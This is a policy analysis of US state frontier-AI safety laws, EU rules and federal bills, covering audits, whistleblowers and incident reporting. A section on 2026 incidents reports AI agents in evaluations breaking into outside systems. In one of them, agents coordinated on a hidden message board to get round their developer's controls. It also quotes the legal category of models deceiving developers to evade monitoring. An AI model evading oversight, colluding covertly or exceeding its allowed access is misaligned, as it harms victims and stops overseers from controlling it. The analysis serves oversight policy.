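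California's law leaves it unclear whether the state may share summaries of internal use with the federal government. It says that the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass on incident reports and employees' reports, but it doesn't mention the summaries. Illinois's clause covers only incident reports. New York's act expressly lets its office share the summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. Sharing matters because an emergency-services office can't itself repair software or screen orders for synthetic DNA, so a warning that stays there has little value.

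The phrase "any assessment" leaves another gap. The framework has to cover the assessment of internal risks, but the company decides how often to assess them. A company that does so every January could send one summary a year and have nothing to report in the other three quarters. California also lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule and inform the office, whereas New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement. A developer on a six-monthly schedule could find a dangerous ability and report it only after open-weight models had acquired it.

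A better rule would require a company to assess a new frontier model before first putting it into extensive internal use, and to notify the agency within days if the result is alarming. The agency could then use the quarterly summaries to catch slower changes. One analyst could read them all, since six large developers would file 24 summaries a year, which would take 48 weeks to read at two weeks each.

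The revenue threshold is most harmful here, because a laboratory that kept its models to itself and used them only to develop better ones might have no revenue. It would then owe no internal-use summary in any of the three states, even though it would fit the purpose of the duty better than almost any other developer.

### Owners and registration

New York has the most detailed register. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names and addresses and three contact people. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information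 materially changes.

The contact details are probably the most useful part. In an emergency, an official needs to reach somebody who can stop a model from running, rather than the press office. The ownership list can help officials determine whether two companies are affiliates whose revenue should be added together, or whether a foreign investor has gained influence over a developer with valuable weights.

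The office must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed. This partly addresses the problem of companies not saying whether the law applies to them, because outsiders can ask why a company is missing from the list. It does not help with smaller frontier developers, which do not have to register.

The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A large developer could easily pay that, though it would also owe its fees and might face other penalties. New York sensibly charges large developers a share of the cost of running the office, so the companies with the most to report pay for the people who read their reports.

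The registration form should take a few hours, so the burden of filing is a poor reason to limit registration to the largest developers. New York could register every frontier developer, exempt the smaller ones from the fees, and learn of new companies before they become large.

### Employees who report dangers

All the duties so far depend on the company telling the truth, so whistleblower rules give the state another source of information. In California, a frontier developer of any size may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Such an employee may have seen a test result that management left out of its summary, and no other duty would reveal that result.

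In court, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The protection also applies to reports of dangers from a frontier developer's smaller foundation models, which the reporting duties do not cover.

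Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share each report with officers and directors in a quarterly briefing, but not with anyone the report accuses. Limiting this duty to large developers makes sense because an anonymous channel does not work well in a company of eight people, where everyone can guess who wrote the message. A client alert, the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), assigns the channel to all frontier developers, but the statute requires it only of large ones.

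The definition of a covered employee includes only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The complaint is well founded, because an engineer who trains a model and sees it behave dangerously may know more than the safety team, yet the new rule does not protect her. California's general labour law would still protect her if she reported a breach of SB 53. But a developer can create a danger without breaking the law, and employees most need a special rule when that happens.

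New York's act has no whistleblower section. Illinois went further than California on internal reporting, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Protection from retaliation costs an honest company almost nothing, so there is no good reason to limit it to a few large developers or to their safety departments.

### The first year in California

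California's law has been in force for nearly a year, but outsiders can check only part of it. Anyone can read the frameworks and release reports on the developers' websites, but the incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

The state's first public reports are due on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals for incidents, and the attorney general will do the same for employees' reports. The law doesn't require such a report on internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many the office received or whether any alarmed it. New York's annual report, which starts in 2028, could fill this gap for New York because it may include anything its office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

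The official reporting system was not ready when the duties began. Early in 2026, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the office had yet to release it and was giving companies contact details in the meantime. This temporary arrangement may have worked well enough with so few companies involved, but it would have been a much bigger problem if thousands of developers had been filing.

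The fullest study of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues consider the law a critical first step, and want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

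That assessment concerns the law's design more than how well companies have complied. Several of the writers worked on the earlier California Report, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another now works at Anthropic, so they have unusual expertise but also a stake in the subject. The January figures will be a more independent test, though a low count could mean either that few incidents occurred or that companies did not report them.

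### Who checks the reports

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects the state to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's remark that the law "does a little, not enough".

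According to CSIS, a July 2025 draft of SB 53 required outside evaluators as a check on companies, but the final text only requires them to disclose to what extent they used any. The first version of New York's bill had a similar requirement, which legislators removed after fierce opposition.

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including the full versions of documents that the developer redacted for the public. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises or forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer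 must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law, where it deviated from it, and how good its internal controls are. The attorney general can use the report to judge whether a lawsuit is worthwhile, and the company's directors can use it to judge whether their safety team has the authority it needs. But the auditor assesses the company mainly against the framework the company wrote. If a developer promises to test once a year whether its models help with biological weapons, but changes its models every two months, an auditor could confirm that the yearly test took place and sign the report even though five of that year's six models went untested.

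The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who will want to be hired again. Financial auditing has the same problem, which independence rules reduce but do not eliminate. A larger difficulty is that AI auditors lack the long-established standards that financial auditors have. MultiState points out that Illinois's start date gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. Requiring audits of small developers as well would worsen the shortage of expertise, so it is reasonable to begin with the few companies whose models matter most.

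California has started to build an AI auditing profession but does not yet require frontier developers to use it. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Despite its title, CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes standards and a registry but no duty on developers to hire an auditor.

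Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see unreleased models during development, which a yearly audit cannot do. But a company can end this voluntary arrangement, and it is most likely to want to when the evaluators have found something serious.

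The White House Accord has a similar weakness, because nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It may still be useful, because a company that has already hired an auditor will find it harder to argue that it can't obey a law requiring one. But another voluntary promise is a rather weak answer to the complaint that nobody verifies compliance.

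In November Newsom published recommendations for a different approach. According to Random Lengths News, the state would set baseline safety standards itself, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Auditors would then have something firmer to check than a company's own promises. The state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. These are only proposals, and their scope needs work. They call for standards for "all AI companies", which taken literally would include the small developers that SB 53 was written to spare.

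### The federal bills

Congress has considered replacing the state laws with a national one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for public comment. Its main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind as likely to be covered.

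The congressional draft was stricter than any state law in some respects. Large developers would have had to publish a safety framework, disclose risk results before each release, and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that already tests models under voluntary agreements, would have certified the auditors and received $300 million over three years.

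In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The new federal duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, which could have left the country without the original state rules or a lasting federal replacement. Labour unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours.

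The sponsors then divided the draft among several committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that eleven bills had passed the House Science Committee but none had reached the full House. The safety duties went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July and assigned to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Developers of frontier models would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations. Companies that only use models built by others would have the lightest duties. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined bill in December.

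According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would instead set a minimum and keep any state law that protects the public more. The sponsors had not published the revised version's full text by the end of November.

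The argument for a single national law is that companies would otherwise have to follow many different state laws. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from CCIA's assumption that AI would be adopted faster. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and the frontier laws can account for very little of the savings because they apply to a handful of developers and have largely the same wording. A company that already complies in California would mainly need to add New York's registration and Illinois's audit.

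State legislators worry more about losing the power to respond. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI" at a conference on 1 December. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, answered that the aim was a consistent national standard, not preemption for its own sake. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to match the strongest protections states had already adopted.

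The Trump administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement saying that some of these laws conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. The state duties therefore remain in force unless a court or Congress removes them.

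The FRONTIER Act bill was still being revised at the start of December 2026, and it will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes a federal law that overrides the state ones less likely than it looked in June. Trahan's minimum seems the more plausible model, but somebody will have to decide which state rules count as more protective. If the bill keeps the draft's six-monthly audits, Illinois's yearly audit would look less protective, but Illinois also requires companies to publish the auditor's report. A court could reasonably rule either way, so Congress would do better to list the state duties that survive.

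## Incident reporting for developers of every size

Most of the duties in the three state laws depend on revenue, but a frontier developer of any size has to report a "critical safety incident". A start-up with a frontier model and no sales doesn't need a safety framework or an auditor, but it must tell the state if it loses control of the model and someone is injured. A company that has trained nothing above 10^26 operations doesn't have to report an accident under these laws, however serious it is.

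### Noticing the incident

A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the company identifies incidents. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, and none of the three laws specifies what a developer should monitor or which records it should keep. Records matter most for AI agents, which may take thousands of steps between human checks. If a developer has deleted its logs by the time a victim complains, it may never learn whether its agent was responsible.

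According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission considers it essential that developers track and document relevant information before anything goes wrong, because the early signs of an incident are often scattered and the company may have overwritten them by the time it learns of the incident.

### Judging whether it counts

Someone at the company then has to decide whether the event meets the legal definition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois copied the list:

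- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour

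Only the last of these can occur before any harm is done. If a thief copies the weights of a leading model but has not yet used them to cause harm, the developer does not have to report the theft. This gap is strange, because a government could do most to limit the damage in the days after a theft.

The threshold for catastrophic harm is much higher still, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

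The same California act uses a wider definition of an incident for its whistleblower rules. This definition also includes a theft of weights that leads to property damage, and it covers any foundation model, whatever its training compute. But it only helps determine which employees the rules protect, so a developer could employ someone to manage the risk of an incident that it would never have to report.

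The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers less extreme events. Developers who sign it commit to reporting incidents. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), an incident can qualify if it seriously harms one person's health, violates fundamental rights, or seriously damages property or the environment. This wider definition may be no easier to apply. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

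### The deadline

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| When the clock starts | On discovering the incident | On determining that it occurred, or on learning enough to reasonably believe so | On learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred | On learning that the model was involved |
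| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |

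The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed sets a deadline of 72 hours, and the National Law Review reports the same figure. Some summaries of the law give 15 days.

When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose engineers see on a Monday that a model has probably caused an injury, and the company's lawyers confirm it the following Monday. In Illinois, the report would be due on Thursday of the first week. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the lawyers finished, and so had 22 days from the first evidence to report it. New York's law includes both starting points, joined by "or", and does not make clear which applies when they differ.

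New York's regulator may be able to settle this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's rulemaking powers as broad. The regulator could also explain what "deceptive techniques" means, but it probably couldn't drop the requirement of death or injury, because that is in the statute.

The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, not necessarily the office that receives ordinary reports. It is required only for events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. An engineer who fears that stolen weights are about to cause a death might read this literally and conclude that the duty does not yet apply.

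Smaller frontier developers must file incident reports on the same deadlines as large ones, but none of the three laws sets a civil penalty if they fail to do so. New York also exempts accredited universities' academic research on AI from the whole act, including incident reporting.

### Triage

The three states require a short form giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A short form suits a tight deadline, but someone has to ask for the rest later, and developers in these states may amend their first report but don't have to. Under the EU's Code, developers must update their reports regularly and keep them for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission also published a template in November 2025. MLex (2025), a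 regulatory news service, reported that it would make the reports more consistent.

Each state office must "review" developers' reports, but none of the laws sets a time limit or requires the office to investigate, reply or warn anyone. Each office therefore decides which reports need attention first. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* includes this triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

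The office should first find out whether the incident is still going on. If an agent is still inside a hospital's network, the office should call the hospital immediately. It should then check whether other companies have the same weakness, because a flaw in widely used testing software could let several developers' models escape in the same week. Reports of incidents that are over and unlikely to recur elsewhere can be analyzed for patterns later.

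An emergency-services office has experience with the first task but probably not with the second, which requires people who understand how developers run their models. The office could get help by sharing reports with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models.

### Who else finds out

California and Illinois may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office may share them with other government bodies at its discretion. None of the three laws requires anyone to tell the victim, or to warn other developers that could suffer the same accident. Data-breach laws may require the company to notify a victim in some cases, but legislators did not write them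 for a model that has escaped from a test.

All three states also let a developer follow federal reporting rules instead, if the state has designated those rules as equivalent or stricter. The New York State Senate usefully added a requirement that the developer send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. California has no such requirement, so its office might have to get the reports from the federal government. Illinois can designate federal rules only if they also require independent audits. These clauses have little effect now because there is no mandatory federal scheme for frontier models.

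No official count of reports received is available yet. California has not yet published its first totals, and Illinois's are not due until January 2029. Because so few companies are covered, officials may struggle to publish anything useful without revealing which company was involved.

### Four incidents from 2026

Several accidents in 2026 were the kind that most people would expect a reporting law to cover. California's law and the EU's Code applied at the time, but the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

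Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

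California's definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks, but there is no sign that this one injured anybody or did $1 billion of damage. The remaining ground for a report is deception. The hidden message board suggests that the agents got round OpenAI's controls, though it is less certain that they deceived OpenAI. OpenAI could also argue that the agents were in an evaluation, but the exemption for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and this one was meant to measure hacking. On balance there is a fair case that OpenAI owed California a report by 4 August, 15 days after it identified its agents. Because these reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether it sent one.

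The second event occurred on 18 June, when a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. California's definition would not cover this event unless it caused an injury or more than $1 billion of damage, or there was evidence that a model deceived OpenAI.

Even if the event had qualified, a shorter deadline would have removed only part of the delay. Australia found out 84 days after the event. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn of it, depending on the date in August, and another 10 to 40 days to report it. At least half of the delay was therefore due to OpenAI not detecting the event. California's law would also have sent the report to the state government, and it does not list foreign governments among those who may receive a copy.

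On 30 July Anthropic publicly disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The news agency Anadolu reported that a malicious software package made by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The misconfiguration suggests that the models attacked real targets by mistake and did not set out to deceive Anthropic. If so, the breaches fit none of California's four categories of reportable incident, and Anthropic had no duty to report them to the state.

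In September Google confirmed that a test had led to a breach in May. Much the same analysis applies, because a breach meets the definition only if it injures someone, does more than $1 billion of damage or involves deceiving the developer.

The EU's Code would probably have required more reporting. The law firm BCLP describes a five-day deadline in the Code for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", a category that would fit all four events better than anything in the state laws. The three companies have signed the Code. It is still unclear how serious a breach has to be to count, and whether the Code covers an attack on an organisation outside Europe during an internal test.

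| Incident | Does it meet the states' definition? | California deadline if it did | New York and Illinois deadline if in force | EU deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Arguably | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Probably not | Between 16 August and 15 September | Between 4 August and 3 September | Between 6 August and 5 September |
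| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Probably not | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 5 days after learning of it |
| Test breach in May (Google) | Probably not | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 5 days after learning of it |

So the state laws might have required only one of the four reports, and that one only after a legal argument. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, the change that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* highlights, would have made no difference to the other three. Changing the definition of a reportable incident would be more useful. If developers had been required to report whenever one of their models got into someone else's computer system without permission, all four events would almost certainly have qualified, and the companies could have known this without having to predict a catastrophe.

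### The case for including small developers

All four incidents happened at very large companies, but little about them depended on the company's size. Anyone who tests an agent on hacking tasks can misconfigure the test. The best open-weight models trail the leading models by only four to seven months in cyberattack tests. By early 2027, a company with ten employees could therefore be running agents about as capable as those that got into Hugging Face, with fewer people watching them.

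An incident-reporting duty also costs a small company very little in a year without incidents, which is the main reason to extend it to small developers before any other duty. The state could also use the reports to learn when small developers become dangerous. California's legislators have accepted that they may one day need a law for smaller companies, but they will have trouble recognising when they need it if small developers never have to report what goes wrong.

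The EU already has an incident-reporting duty that doesn't depend on the developer's size. Article 73 of the AI Act applies to serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, a category based mainly on what a system is used for. According to draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025), one purpose of these reports is to let authorities take corrective measures in time. The EU has since postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest, so it's too early to judge from this scheme how well small companies cope.

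There is no good public evidence on how often small developers have serious incidents. They may hardly ever have them, and a reporting duty would then be a small burden and produce few reports. But if small developers have them more often, the present laws would not reveal it, because California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models but do not address developers that have only less powerful models.

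### What small developers can see

The first objection is that a small company is less likely to notice an incident. If it has released a model's weights, it can't see what people do with their copies. Even if it runs the model itself, it may have nobody whose job is to read the logs.

Small companies can be expected to file fewer reports because they learn of fewer incidents, but they should still report those they know about. The duty should begin when a developer actually learns of an incident, for example from a victim or a security researcher. A general duty to monitor would cost far more, and developers could not comply with it for downloaded copies of their models.

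The law would also have to settle who reports when one company has modified another's model. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a frontier model, and a second company fine-tunes a copy that then injures someone. The Illinois act requires a frontier developer to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but it is unclear whether the altered copy still counts as the original developer's model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, included a clause that would have answered the question, but the final act left it out. Under that clause, the original developer would not have counted as the frontier developer of the altered version, and the second company would have counted only if it met the definition itself. Hardly any fine-tuning uses 10^26 operations, so in most cases nobody would have had to report.

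A better rule would make whoever was running the model report the incident, and then have the agency tell the original developer. The company running the model has the logs, and the original developer may be the only one that can warn its other users.

### What they can be expected to judge

It is also unreasonable to ask a company without a lawyer to decide whether a model's behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's lawyers could argue about that phrase for weeks. A small developer would either report everything or, more likely, conclude that the law didn't apply to it.

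Small developers should have a different test, based on facts they can check: whether the model got into a system without permission, whether someone stole unreleased weights, and whether anyone has credibly told the company that its model contributed to a death, a serious injury or a major crime. An employee could answer these questions in an afternoon. This test would miss some subtle deception by a model, but a small company probably would not have detected that anyway.

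None of these questions would cover the biology firm in the earlier example, which finds that its fine-tuned model can design toxins. Nothing has happened yet, so the discovery isn't an incident in the ordinary sense. The law would need another question about dangerous abilities that a developer has confirmed in its own tests.

### How many reports an agency could handle

Agencies may receive more reports than they can read, and heavy penalties for failing to report tend to make this worse by encouraging companies to report trivial events. The severity of the problem depends mostly on how long each report takes to assess. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,000 small developers each send two short forms a year. At 15 minutes a form, an analyst would need 1,000 hours to read all 4,000. If one in fifty needed a full eight-hour day, those would take another 640 hours. One analyst could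 just about do all of this in a year, whereas 2,000 full safety reports would occupy 80 analysts.

Reports from the public would be harder to manage. At the same 15 minutes each, 50,000 complaints about chatbots would keep more than six analysts busy for a year. Software could group the duplicates, and the office could put reports from victims of break-ins in a separate queue. The office would still have to accept that it will sometimes give an important report too low a priority.

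### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. For example, an agent might leave its test environment but get blocked by a firewall, or a thief might get into a developer's network but fail to copy the weights. Near misses usually outnumber disasters, so they can reveal a weakness while it is still easy to fix. The states' definitions exclude them, apart from some cases of deception. The official totals may therefore be close to zero in a normal year, and the legislature would learn almost nothing from them about whether the risk was growing.

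Requiring developers to report every near miss would be a mistake. Nobody could define the term precisely, and a company that looked hard for problems would have to report far more of them than a careless one. A voluntary, confidential channel would probably work better, provided companies could trust it. One model is American aviation, where pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can.

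The state laws provide only part of this protection. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so competitors can't obtain them that way. But in Illinois the reports go directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue the developer under the act, and New York's office must consider sending them to that state's attorney general. According to act legal, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though it remains to be seen whether authorities will treat it that way. A state could go further and promise not to use a voluntary near-miss report as evidence against the company that sent it, unless the company lied or acted deliberately.

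Confidentiality should not prevent the agency from publishing what it learns from an incident. It could remove the company's name and tell other developers that, for instance, a particular way of isolating agents had failed. This would be easier if agencies used matching forms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has written a common reporting framework for AI incidents, and the European Commission wants to align with it wherever possible. The American states could use the same fields without changing who has to report.

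### Reports from victims, users and the public

Hugging Face knew about the July attack at least four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Victims will often know first, because they can see the damage while the developer sees only a test that seems to be running normally. Outside reports are also the best way to learn of incidents that small developers might miss. If a developer decides to keep an incident quiet, the only other source is a whistleblower, and a company of five has fewer potential whistleblowers than a large one.

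Each of the three state laws requires a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. The agency must review developers' reports, but it "may" review those from the public. The form also asks why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether the developer was using the model internally, questions that a hospital that finds an intruder in its records can't answer. The hospital may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, let alone which company trained the model or with how much compute.

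The public form should ask for what a victim knows, such as when the event happened, which systems it affected, and any addresses or account names the intruder left in the logs. The agency could then ask the likely developers whether they recognised the activity. If it had done this with Hugging Face's evidence on 16 July, OpenAI might have found its agents sooner. The same method would work for a small developer's model, as long as the agency had the power to ask companies below the frontier as well as those that already have to report.

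## Duties for smaller developers and for open-weight releases

When an agency asks a small company about an intrusion, that company will often have never filed a report. In California, frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have only a few duties, and most other small developers have none. The European Union requires documents from many more companies, but exempts most open-source developers from half of those documents.

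### California's lower tier

When a smaller frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must post its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. An employee could write this in an afternoon, and none of it describes the model's dangers. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, tell its safety staff about their whistleblower rights, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

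The penalty clause in AGORA's copy of the act names only large frontier developers, so the attorney general would have to try using California's general law against unlawful business practices to pursue a start-up. But a court could conclude that legislators left small developers out on purpose. The whistleblower rules have more force, because an employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company directly.

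The lower tier may not have any members yet. To be in it, a company would have to spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run while earning less than $500 million a year, and CSIS puts both of the developers it counted above 10^26 operations in the upper tier. A secretive start-up could be in the lower tier without outsiders knowing. Legislators could close the gap in the penalties now, while few companies, if any, would be affected, for example with a fine capped at 1% of revenue.

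### Europe's basic documentation

The EU's lower tier is for providers of "general-purpose" models, a term that the AI Act defines loosely. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simpler test: a model normally counts if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose that threshold because training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations. It had proposed a different threshold, but dropped it because several of the smaller models used to set it came from academic groups and non-profits.

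The threshold of 10^23 operations has exceptions. The rules don't cover a model that only transcribes speech, even if its training took 10^24 operations, but they can cover an unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23. The guidelines aren't legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

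A provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the AI Office
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. None of these duties requires a developer to look for dangerous abilities in its models, so they would help a business customer or a copyright holder more than an official worried about biological weapons.

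The AI Act gives small companies little relief. A recital calls for simpler ways for them to comply, but size alone doesn't exempt a provider from any of the four duties. The maximum fine is at least €15 million for everyone, so a company with €2 million in revenue could in theory be fined more than seven times its yearly sales. The Commission promises a proportionate approach and would presumably fine such a company far less. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has also been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them since 2 August 2026.

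### The relief for open-source models

Open-source developers get more relief. They don't have to keep the technical documentation, prepare information for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, and license the model so that anyone can obtain, use, modify and redistribute it for free.

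Many "open" models fail this test. A licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use, or if it requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get separate permission. Meta's Llama licences have required this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Developers may still sell optional support, and may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety.

The Commission reasons that a developer who publishes all this has already disclosed most of what the documents would contain. But published weights reveal little about the training data, so open-source developers still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish the data summary.

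This relief ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed that threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so it should often learn of a large open-weight model months before anyone can download it. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer reached it. A developer can contest the presumption, but promising safeguards won't exempt it from the duties.

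### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company normally becomes responsible when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a base model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the threshold would be 2 × 10^24 operations.

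A company that crosses the limit usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the base model poses systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models, including risk assessment and incident reporting.

A modifier that can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took must instead use a third of the legal threshold. That limit is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other, and it can be oddly low. If a base model took 5 × 10^26 operations, a modifier that knows the figure can use up to 1.7 × 10^26 before it becomes a provider, while one without the figure becomes a provider at a fiftieth of that amount.

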